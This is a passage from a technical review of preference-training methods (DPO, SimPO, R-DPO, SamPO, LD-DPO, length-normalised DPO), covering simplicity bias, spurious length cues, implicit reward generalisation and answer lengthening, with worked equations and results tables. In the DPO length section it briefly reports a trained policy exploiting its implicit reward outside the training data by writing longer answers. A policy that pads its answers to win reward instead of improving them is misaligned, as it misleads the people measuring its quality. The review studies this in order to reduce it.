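The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), and its standard examples are image classifiers that rely on an object's background or texture. One common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions of their input rather than complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form of this bias in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The networks relied only on the simplest of several features, even though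 each feature was enough on its own to predict every label.

Language models also seem to learn simple statistics first. Research reviewed in *Position* (2026) found that their predictions track the overall frequency of tokens very early in training, and that a subnetwork that predicts each token from the previous one also forms early. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) derives a simplicity bias for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It notes that a model can often predict the same text from specific words, sentence templates, style or topic, so a low loss may only mean that the model has learned to use the easiest of these.

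The most relevant evidence comes from separate reward models. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) measured a reward model's average confidence in the correct label of each training pair. The higher the confidence, the more often the chosen response was the longer one. When the reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer response. For DPO, *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the speed of weight updates depends on how easily preferred examples can be distinguished from dispreferred ones; differences in length are very easy to distinguish.

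Quality is sometimes easy to learn too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) examined which pairs a 2.8B model found easy under DPO, and in most of them the chosen response was unambiguously better. The hard pairs were substantially longer. A policy that gets an easy pair right therefore isn't necessarily relying on a surface feature.

A network may also learn a feature early without relying on it at the end of training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) cites image networks that learned colour before shape but ended up classifying by shape. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites work in which networks that relied on a spurious feature had still learned the intended one, and retraining the last layer recovered the intended feature. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in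 Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) notes that the simple feature is sometimes the best predictor available.

There is also some doubt about what causes the simplicity bias. *Position* suggests that networks may favour frequent patterns, which only happen to be simple. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes much of the bias to design choices, especially activation functions. These doubts matter less for preference training, since list markers and stock opening phrases are both simple and frequent. A bigger problem is that the classic experiments trained networks from scratch, while preference training starts from a pretrained model, which may already represent quality well.

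### A pairwise loss depends only on differences

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, make this premise precise for a simplified policy. They describe each response by a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$, some "core" (the ones that determine the preference) and some spurious, and they assume that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in those features. The DPO loss on a pair becomes

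$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\tilde\theta^{\top}\Delta\phi\big),\qquad \Delta\phi=\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)$$

where $\tilde\theta$ contains the weights that training has added to each feature. If both answers are accurate, accuracy cancels and the pair teaches nothing about it. If one is also longer, length remains in $\Delta\phi$, and nothing in the loss distinguishes it from the reason for the preference.

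In this setting, a spurious feature gains weight in two ways. It may predict the label directly because chosen responses have more of it on average, or it may correlate with a core feature and pick up some of that feature's predictive value. Both effects depend only on the distribution of the pairs, so collecting more pairs from the same distribution removes neither.

Preference training can learn from any feature that separates the preferred response from the rejected one. This alone doesn't favour surface features, because quality separates the responses too. Pairs that are nearly identical except in quality would help isolate it, but they are hard to learn from. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that when two responses have similar wording, making one more likely and the other less likely largely counteract each other.

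### A worked example with two features

Suppose a reward has only two inputs, length and quality. In every pair, the responses differ by 1 in length and by 0.1 in quality, measured in units that reflect how strongly the network represents each feature. The chosen response is longer in 65% of pairs and better in 75%. The loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(w_L\,d_L+w_Q\,d_Q\big),\qquad d_L=\pm1,\quad d_Q=\pm0.1$$

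Both weights start at zero, so each pair has weight $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$. The sizes of the first gradients are

$$\text{length: }\tfrac12(0.65-0.35)\times1=0.15,\qquad \text{quality: }\tfrac12(0.75-0.25)\times0.1=0.025$$

The length weight grows six times as fast as the quality weight, although length is the worse predictor. The reward multiplies each weight by its feature, so after one step length contributes 60 times as much to the reward gap as quality does.

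Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and length and quality agree with the labels independently. The length weight then reaches 90% of its final value after about 100 steps, but quality takes about 3,800 steps to contribute more to the reward than length does. Until then, the reward ranks every pair in which the two features disagree by length, so it ranks 65% of all pairs correctly. Afterwards it ranks those pairs by quality, and 75% of all pairs are ranked correctly.

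Training to convergence doesn't remove the length preference. The final weights are 0.62 for length and 11.0 for quality, which contribute 0.62 and 1.10 to the reward gap. Given two equally good answers, the reward still gives the longer one a 65% chance of winning. This is a small example of Moya and colleagues' point about unlimited data.

A strong shortcut also slows the learning of quality, because the pairs that the shortcut ranks correctly get less weight in training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists this effect, called gradient starvation, among the explanations of simplicity bias. The effect is mild in the example, where the gradient for quality falls from 0.025 to 0.023 once the reward has learned length. If length agreed with the labels in 95% of pairs, the gradient would fall to 0.005.

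Adding SimPO's margin would increase both first gradients by the same factor, so the gradient for length would still be six times the gradient for quality. The optimiser matters more. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent size. Adam's first steps would change the two weights by about the same amount, so length would contribute 10 times as much to the reward as quality, instead of 60 times. The example shows how a weak but prominent cue can affect the reward more than quality does, but its exact ratios shouldn't be applied to a real model.

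### When the argument fails

If the chosen response were longer in exactly half of the pairs, the first gradient for length would be zero. Balancing the data this way stops length from predicting the label directly, but length can still gain weight if it correlates with quality, once the reward has learned something about quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, length biases survived balancing. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that simplicity bias can do harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, because some groups of examples may be harder for a model than others.

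Moya and colleagues instead add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature, with the label assigned at random. If $m$ is the reward gap on a tie and $d$ the difference in its spurious features, the gradient of the tie's loss is

$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,d$$

A tie's effect on training is zero while the policy is indifferent between the two responses and grows as the policy develops a preference. Ties therefore can't stop the policy from learning to favour length first, but they weaken that preference later. Adding one tie for each ordinary pair in the example would reduce the final length weight from 0.62 to about 0.26, and the longer of two equally good answers would win a predicted 56% of the time instead of 65%.

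The example would change more if the pretrained model represented quality strongly. If quality differed by more than 0.6 instead of 0.1, its weight would grow faster than that of length from the first step, and above about 0.77 quality would also contribute more to the reward. Nobody can measure such scales directly in a real model, so this is probably the most uncertain part of the argument. To address the problem, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* uses a small proxy model, trained for about a third of an epoch, to find examples that contain an easy feature. It then repeats or rephrases the difficult examples so that the main model learns both kinds of feature at more similar speeds.

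Early stopping keeps the length preference small. After 10 steps in the example, the longer of two equally good answers would win a predicted 53% of the time. But the reward has also learned almost nothing about quality, so it still depends almost entirely on length. Stopping early would help more if the spurious cue were learned more slowly than quality. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes an analogous trade-off in the amount of data. As data increase, learners move from simple shortcuts to complex features once the better predictions justify the added complexity. Limiting the data can therefore protect against complex features that are unreliable.

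### An implicit reward generalises through wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of getting a reward from the same language model. An explicit reward model computes the reward from the hidden representation of the whole response, a vector inside the network that tends to encode meaning. An implicit reward model uses the log-probability of the response relative to a reference model, as in DPO. Both can be trained from the same starting model, with the same data and loss.

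They ask how one training step on a pair $(y_w,y_l)$ changes the reward of some other response $z$. To keep the algebra tractable, they hold the hidden representations $h$ fixed and train only the final layer. For the explicit model, with learning rate $\eta$ and pair weight $g$,

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(z)=\eta g\,\langle h_z,\;h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\rangle$$

The reward of $z$ rises if its representation is more closely aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one, whatever words it uses. For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens:

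$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(z)\approx\eta g\beta^2\Big(\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^{w}\,\langle h_{z_{<i}},h_{y_{w,<j}}\rangle-\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^{l}\,\langle h_{z_{<i}},h_{y_{l,<j}}\rangle\Big)$$

Here $h_{z_{<i}}$ represents the prompt and the part of $z$ before its $i$th token. The coefficient $\rho_{ij}$ lies between −2 and 2 and depends on the tokens themselves. It is positive when token $i$ of $z$ matches token $j$ of the training response. When they differ, it can be negative, and usually is if each token would have been likely in the other's place. Next-token probabilities add to one, so raising the probability of "yes" can lower the probability of "certainly". Training on a chosen response may therefore lower the reward of another response that means the same thing.

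In the simplest case, this prevents generalisation altogether. Razin and colleagues prove that with fixed representations and one-token responses, an implicit reward model can fit its training pairs perfectly and remain at exactly 50% accuracy on tokens absent from them. Each token has its own row of weights in the final layer, and the loss has no gradient for the rows of absent tokens, so the reward gap between two such tokens never changes. With a reference model, that gap is zero. In a reference-free method, by the same reasoning, it would stay at the starting policy's log-probability gap, and accuracy would stay at the starting policy's level. SimPO's length normalisation and margin make no difference in this case, because the length is one and the margin only changes the weights of the pairs.

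The first experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement in a few fixed phrasings, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models, built on four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This is far below chance, so training had reversed their ranking of the paraphrases. The setup was extreme, with 80 training prompts, eight stock phrasings and 50 passes over the data.

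A larger experiment fully fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or 1,000 maths pairs from RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the UltraFeedback test responses, and RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, supplied further test pairs in maths and code. The table gives average accuracies.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
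| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
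| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The chat results support the premise less clearly than the headline comparison suggests. Implicit models do worse on paraphrases, but they already did worse on the original test set, and paraphrasing lowers accuracy by nearly the same amount for both types (6.5 and 6.7 points). Translation into French changes almost every token, yet accuracy falls by 10.7 points for the explicit models and only 3.0 for the implicit ones, which had less room to fall because they started closer to 50%. Razin and colleagues explain the gap on the original test set by noting that the test responses also express familiar kinds of content in unfamiliar wording. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the translation results.

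The maths comparison is much cleaner. The explicit and implicit models both reached 97% on RewardMATH, but on RewardBench's maths pairs the explicit models scored 99% while the implicit ones fell to near chance. On code, which neither training set was designed to cover, the implicit models did better after training on either set. Relying on tokens therefore doesn't always hurt when the data changes, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

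The researchers also tested whether implicit models do worse because they must learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. The result counts against this explanation. On a puzzle that involves finding a route through every point of a graph, an implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but never generated one.

These results suggest why some surface features spread so easily. A list marker is the same token in a recipe and in tax advice, so a policy that learns to favour it in one can also favour it in the other. The facts that make the two answers good share little wording. An explicit reward model avoids this dependence on tokens, but it can still learn to reward length, as *A Long Way to Go* found.

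Razin and colleagues tested a reference-free reward only once, with Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback. Without the reference model, the reward was still less accurate than the explicit models on reworded responses and similarly or more accurate on maths and code. That reward was the summed log-probability, without length normalisation or a margin, so it resembles CPO's preference term more than SimPO's. Dividing by length would rescale the two sums in the formula for $\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}$ without changing the sign of any $\rho_{ij}$, so SimPO's reward should depend on wording in much the same way, though they did not test it.

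## Longer answers when log-probabilities are summed

A summed log-probability can only fall as a response gets longer, so long responses score below short ones. Policies trained on summed scores still tend to write longer answers than they did before training, because a preference loss gives most weight to the pairs that the score ranks wrongly. When the score favours short text, those are mostly pairs whose chosen response is the longer one.

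In the earlier worked example, with a 200-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one, the summed rewards gave a gap of −8 and a weight of almost 1. Reversing the labels gives a gap of +8 and a weight of about 0.0003, so the original pair has about 3,000 times the weight of the reversed one. A dataset with equal numbers of both versions would be balanced for length, but nearly all of the training signal would come from pairs with a longer chosen response.

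Meng and colleagues argue that when the preferred response is the longer one, training has to inflate the probability of long text to make up for its lower summed log-probability. Suppose training gave every response a summed log-probability of −120, whatever its length. The average per token would then be −1.2 for 100 tokens, −0.6 for 200 and −0.3 for 400, which correspond to geometric mean token probabilities of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.74. A 400-token response would have to consist of very predictable tokens. Repetition is an easy way to produce them, because language models give high probability to phrases that already occur in the text.

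That explains why long text gains probability, but a policy generates one token at a time, without using the summed log-probability of the whole response. Its answers get longer only if it continues where it used to stop. Training could cause this in two ways. It raises the probability of every token in the long chosen response, including those that continue past a natural stopping point. It also lowers the probability of every token in the short rejected response, normally including the end token.

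### SimPO without length normalisation

Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO's reward and retrained two Mistral 7B models. Lengths in the table are comparable only within a column.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Length, AlpacaEval 2 | Length, Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, before preference training | 8.4% | 6.2% | 1.3% | 914 | 521 |
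| Base, SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 16.6% | 1,868 | 699 |
| Base, SimPO with sums | 11.9% | 13.2% | 9.4% | 2,345 | 851 |
| Instruct, before preference training | 17.1% | 14.7% | 12.6% | 1,676 | 486 |
| Instruct, SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 21.0% | 2,193 | 539 |
| Instruct, SimPO with sums | 19.1% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 2,067 | 679 |

Summing log-probabilities removed most of SimPO's gain in length-controlled win rate for both models, and Meng and colleagues report that it led to long, repetitive output. The answers were 22% to 26% longer than SimPO's in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, the Instruct model on AlpacaEval 2, they were 6% shorter, but the length-controlled win rate still fell by 13 points.

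The size of the damage is uncertain. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports length-controlled win rates for SimPO without length normalisation of 30.5% on Mistral Instruct and 42.4% on Llama 3 8B Instruct, only about 2 points below what Meng and colleagues reported *with* normalisation. The setups differ, and DPO scored 20.3% on Mistral Instruct in the later paper but 26.8% in the earlier one. Even so, the summed version scored 10 points above DPO in the later paper, whereas it had scored 8 points below DPO in the earlier one. The tuning of $\beta$ may explain much of this disagreement. A $\beta$ of 2 suits averages, but on the worked pair it would turn a difference of −80 between the sums into a gap of −160, so a summed reward needs a far smaller value.

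Other methods that use sums give mixed evidence too. In Meng and colleagues' comparison of nine methods on AlpacaEval 2, CPO produced the longest answers in three of four settings, and its answers on Mistral Instruct were 48% longer than SimPO's. SLiC-HF's answers were never the longest. Both methods combine pairwise comparison with imitation of good responses, so their results don't isolate the effect of summing.

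Meng and colleagues also measured the Spearman (rank) correlation between the average log-probability of held-out responses and their length. It was 0.82 for SimPO with sums, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The starting model had a correlation similar to SimPO's, so SimPO training changed it little, while using sums more than doubled it. We would expect this if summing inflated the log-probabilities of long text, because if all totals were equal, the average would rise strictly with length and the correlation would be exactly 1.

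Meng and colleagues imprecisely describe the 0.82 as a correlation between reward and length. The reward in that run was the summed log-probability, but the correlation uses the average. They also used averages to calculate the summed model's negative reward gap on pairs with a shorter chosen response. By its own summed reward, the model may have ranked many of those pairs correctly from the start, which would explain why it learned so little from them.

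The correlation is evidence of what the policy learned in training, but it is a poor guide to how long the policy's answers will be. Meng and colleagues note in a footnote that DPO has a higher correlation than SimPO, yet its answers are of comparable length or slightly shorter. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO's answers were shorter in three of four settings, by as much as 21%. As a stronger sign that SimPO barely exploits length, they point out that its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. That is true in three settings but not for Mistral Instruct, where the length-controlled rate is 32.1% and the raw rate is 34.8%.

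### Length growth under DPO

DPO's reward starts at zero for every response, so long responses don't start with a lower reward than short ones. DPO can still lengthen answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) showed this by training Pythia, a 2.8 billion parameter model, on two sets of human preferences: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR).

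Chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones in both datasets, averaging 79.6 tokens compared with 75.7 in HH, and 37.9 compared with 35.2 in TL;DR. After training with DPO, the policy's answers were about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than is typical of the data. Lower values of $\beta$, which let the policy move further from the reference, produced longer answers.

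On HH, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, while length kept increasing for the rest of the two epochs. Park and colleagues suspect that under DPO the model quickly learned a feature that the judge overvalues, then failed to learn the harder aspects of quality. This fits the earlier argument that models learn prominent features first, though a biased judge can also hide later improvements.

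Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward to explain how such a small difference in the data could double the length of answers. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the human-labelled responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers generated by the trained policy. They conclude that the policy exploits the reward outside the range of its training data, much as an RLHF policy exploits a separate reward model.

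However, part of that correlation follows from the definition of the reward, which sums the log-ratio of policy to reference probability over all tokens. When the policy itself generates the tokens, the expected value of each log-ratio is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. A policy's own longer answers therefore tend to accumulate more reward, even if training has taught it nothing about length. Scoring long and short answers written by another model would avoid this problem. Without such a test, the evidence that length doubled is much stronger than the evidence for why it did.

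Later results suggest that the doubling is also near the upper end of how much DPO lengthens answers. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its Tülu 2 models, found that DPO lengthened answers by 15% at 7 billion parameters and 37% at 13 billion. Answer length may not change at all in models that have already had preference training, though measurements differ. For Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, the group that developed SamPO measured average lengths of 421 tokens before DPO and 422 after, while the group that developed LD-DPO measured 326 and 393. Both methods are modified versions of DPO that appear below.

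### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues' remedy, usually called R-DPO, starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, so that each token costs the policy $\alpha$. Repeating DPO's algebra with this penalised reward gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Because the penalty is added to the gap, length accounts for part of the label and the policy's probabilities don't have to. With $\alpha=0.01$, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer adds 1 to the gap, and the pair's initial weight drops from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The extra term therefore works like a target margin that depends on length, which in this example is 1 when the chosen response is shorter and −1 when it is longer.

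The penalised models still wrote somewhat longer answers than the starting model, but the lengths were no longer far outside those in the data. At the same $\beta$, their win rate against the datasets' chosen responses, as judged by GPT-4, was slightly higher than DPO's on HH and slightly lower on TL;DR, and neither difference was statistically significant. This result is encouraging because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. When Park and colleagues compared penalised runs with high-$\beta$ DPO runs of the same average length, the penalised runs won by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR.

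The penalty also broke the link between response length and divergence from the reference model. At the same response length, the penalised policies had diverged further than ordinary DPO policies, so they had changed in ways other than getting longer. On HH, the final penalised model had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with almost half the response length and less than 40% of the divergence.

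R-DPO has had smaller effects elsewhere. In Meng and colleagues' four settings, its answers were 1% to 10% shorter than DPO's. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) added it to iterative DPO, which alternates between generating new pairs and training on them. Average length fell from 1,709 to 1,613, and the length-controlled win rate hardly changed.

A strong penalty can overshoot instead. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters on MultiPref, a human-annotated dataset. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but the resulting policy slightly preferred the shorter response in the test pairs. This is probably because R-DPO penalises every token equally, whether it is padding or a necessary step in an explanation. The AI judge was little help in choosing between the methods, because it ranked the 8-billion-parameter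 versions in order of answer length.

### Biased labels and biased sums

The older explanation for DPO's verbosity is that labellers prefer longer answers and the policy learns this preference. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) contains a fairly clean test of this. One model learned from pairs in which the larger generator's response was always labelled as better, and a second learned from the same responses relabelled by GPT-4o. The second model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 200 characters longer. Labels alone can therefore change length, though here only by a sentence or two.

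Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO's formula also contributes to longer answers. The reward gap is a sum over the chosen response's tokens minus a sum over the rejected response's tokens. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the first sum has three times as many terms, and the gap can grow large through length alone. When the chosen response is shorter, the gap is too small. Lu and colleagues say that pairs with an overestimated gap contribute more to training.

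A longer chosen response contributes more token-level terms to the gradient. But DPO multiplies those terms by a weight that falls as the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows, so overestimating the gap reduces the pair's influence later in training. These effects oppose each other, and the formula doesn't show which is larger.

SamPO removes the difference in the number of terms by summing over the same number of tokens for both responses in a pair. It uses every token of the shorter response and draws an equal number at random from the longer one. In the example, 100 of the longer response's 300 tokens would count.

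To test the argument, Lu and colleagues selected 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the chosen response was longer than the rejected one and another 27,000 in which it was shorter. They then trained a 13 billion parameter Tülu 2 model on each set. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
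| Chosen response longer | 51.0% | 50.8% |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.6% | 49.7% |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0% | 52.8% |

On the second set, DPO reduced accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, from 37% before preference training to 6% after. SamPO reached 34% with the same pairs and labels, so the way the loss sums token log-probabilities affects accuracy.

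The experiment doesn't rule out the labels as a cause, though. Length still predicts every label in the second set, with shorter answers now preferred, although Lu and colleagues describe that set as erasing length as a distinguishing feature. DPO may have failed because it learned far too strong a preference for shorter answers. If so, the labels determine whether the policy moves towards longer or shorter answers, and summing the log-probabilities makes it move further.

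Their measurements of answer length, again with the 13-billion-parameter model, suggest that sampling tokens solves only part of the problem. The averaged version of DPO in the table divides each response's reward by the response's length, then multiplies by the pair's mean length to restore the scale.

| Method | Average length in tokens | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
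| Starting model | 262 | 10.0% |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% |
| R-DPO | 250 | 13.4% |
| DPO with averaged rewards | 283 | 14.5% |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% |

SamPO had the highest win rate but removed only 30% of the length that DPO had added. Averaging removed 81%, but its win rate was slightly lower than DPO's. SamPO's effect also varies with the data. In Lu and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, it cut DPO's answers from 250 to 113 tokens on HH but lengthened them from 54 to 70 on TL;DR. At both model sizes in *BA-DPO*, policies trained with SamPO wrote longer answers than those trained with DPO.

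Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, also blame the algorithm, for a different reason. They differentiate DPO's loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find that the sizes of the derivatives have the ratio

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right|=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}$$

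A long response has a tiny probability, so the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to that probability is much larger for the longer of the two responses. Liu and colleagues infer that when the chosen response is longer, DPO mainly makes it more likely. When the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly makes that response less likely, which doesn't necessarily make the shorter chosen response more likely.

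The algebra is correct, but the inference is weak. Training changes the probabilities only indirectly, through the model's parameters, and a tiny probability also changes by tiny amounts. The two derivatives have exactly the same size when taken with respect to log-probabilities, as they do in DPO's gradient. Length still affects the update because a longer response contributes more token terms, as Lu and colleagues argue.

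Their method, LD-DPO, works on those terms. If $\ell$ is the length of the shorter response in the pair, LD-DPO counts the first $\ell$ tokens of each response in full and multiplies the log-probabilities of any later tokens by a factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{i\le \ell}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\kappa\sum_{i>\ell}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

Setting $\kappa=1$ gives ordinary DPO, and setting $\kappa=0$ removes the contribution of every token past the length of the shorter response. The best values for instruction-tuned models were 0.3 for Llama 2 13B, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B. Because $\kappa=0$ was never best, the extra tokens must carry some information about quality. Liu and colleagues think that more capable models need less correction, although three models are too few to establish this.

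Across six settings, LD-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were between 8% and 39% shorter than DPO's, and its length-controlled win rates were higher in all six. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, answers averaged 393 tokens with DPO and 308 with LD-DPO, while the win rate rose from 40.2% to 44.0%. The starting model averaged 326 tokens, so DPO had lengthened its answers, while LD-DPO made them slightly shorter.

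Liu and colleagues attribute the longer answers mainly to the push towards long chosen responses, but an ablation on the same model counts against this. Discounting only the chosen response's extra tokens shortened answers by 41 tokens, and discounting only the rejected response's extra tokens shortened them by 42. The second result is surprising, because weakening the push against long rejected responses might be expected to make answers longer. Suppressing a long rejected response may also suppress its end token, which would train the policy to keep writing once an answer is long, but this explanation is untested.

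The evidence on DPO therefore supports both causes of longer answers, labels that favour longer responses and a loss that sums over unequal numbers of tokens. The evidence that the loss is a cause is stronger for a summed reward without a reference model. DPO starts by weighting every pair equally, whereas the reference-free sum gives far more weight from the first step to pairs with a longer chosen response, even when the labels are balanced.

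### Length control in open training recipes

Several open training recipes now keep DPO's reference model and borrow SimPO's division by length. The Allen Institute for AI adopted this combination for its 8 and 70 billion parameter models in *Tulu 3* (2024). The reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}{|y|}$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is DPO's implicit reward, here with $\beta=5$. A token in a 50-token response then has a coefficient of 0.1, the same as in ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.1$, while a token in a 500-token response has a coefficient of 0.01. The stated reason is that normalisation should intuitively reduce the length bias common in human and model preferences.

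The developers chose length-normalised DPO after comparing methods on UltraFeedback with an early version of the model. The starting model averaged 55.7 on the benchmarks. Two SimPO runs scored 51.8 and 52.9, ordinary DPO scored 55.2, and the best run with length-normalised DPO scored 57.3.

The comparison is less decisive than those figures suggest. The six runs of length-normalised DPO scored between 46.8 and 57.3, and only two beat the starting model. The highest-scoring run lasted one epoch, while the single run of ordinary DPO lasted three. Among the normalised runs with the same learning rate and number of epochs as ordinary DPO, the best scored 55.7, only half a point more than ordinary DPO. These benchmark scores also don't measure answer length, so they aren't evidence that normalisation made answers shorter.

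*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites the Tülu 3 recommendation and uses the normalised loss for six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Apertus, OLMo 2 and SmolLM 3. It also describes ordinary DPO as inherently length-normalised. This is true only in the sense that the reference model cancels the initial disadvantage of long responses. DPO still adds up more terms for a longer response. By contrast, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats summed log-probabilities as the standard setting and the normalised version with $\beta=5$ as a separate OLMo setting.

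Researchers also use normalisation as a safeguard when the responses in their data differ greatly in length. Curci and colleagues found that length was a trivial shortcut in pairs from some Qwen and Gemma generators, and used a length-normalised loss to control for it. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a 4 billion parameter Qwen3.5 model on 549 pairs, of which 378 concerned style. It added an imitation term to DPO and normalised for length because the policy could otherwise win the style pairs "on length alone". Even with normalisation, a policy could still learn a length preference from the labels.

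*Olmo 3* (2025) also addresses length in the preference data, where a significant share of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones before filtering. Controlling length at the DPO stage made the model's answers substantially shorter but lowered its benchmark scores. The developers accepted the lower scores, and after the reinforcement learning stage, the length-controlled model performed better than the one without length control.

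## What dividing by length rewards instead

Dividing a response's log-probability by its length removes the disadvantage that long responses have under a summed score. The policy is then scored on its average log-probability per token, which it can raise without writing a better answer.

### The assumption behind the division

Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, derives length normalisation from an assumption about the labeller. Reward models and model judges tend to score longer responses higher, and for some models the reward grows linearly with length, a finding she takes from *A Long Way to Go*. She therefore writes the labeller's reward as

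$$r_{\text{LM}}(x,y)=|y|\,r^*(x,y)$$

where $r^*$ is the reward per token, which the policy should maximise. Setting $r^*$ equal to the average log-probability and putting the difference between two responses into a logistic function gives SimPO's loss with $\beta=1$ and no margin. Malladi calls the derivation "hand-wavy" and says that she worked backwards from the division to a justification for it.

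An average log-probability is never positive, so multiplying it by length makes longer responses score lower, which contradicts the assumption that the labeller prefers them. Adding a constant $c$ to $r^*$ fixes this without changing the loss, because the constant cancels in the difference between two responses.

A larger problem is that the labels still come from $r_{\text{LM}}$. Suppose a 300-token response earns 0.01 per token and a 100-token response earns 0.02. The totals are 3 and 2, so the labeller will probably choose the longer one. The normalised loss then trains the policy to give that response the higher average, although it earns half as much per token. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r_{\text{LM}}$, the loss that fits them is

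$$-\log\sigma\Big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+c\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

This is a summed score plus the length term from R-DPO. Taken literally, the assumption supports Park and colleagues' correction better than it supports dividing by length. Malladi acknowledges the gap, saying there is no reason to believe that $r^*$ obeys the Bradley-Terry model.

The assumption does not hold at all for other labellers. If a labeller adds a fixed bonus per token regardless of quality, the correction is to subtract the total bonus instead of dividing by length. If a labeller ignores length, or penalises padding as some judges from 2026 do, there is no bonus to remove, and dividing by length can penalise useful detail. In the earlier medicine example, suppose the answer with six side effects had 240 tokens and the one with two had 60. The shorter answer would contain more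 side effects per token (0.033 against 0.025) but be less useful.

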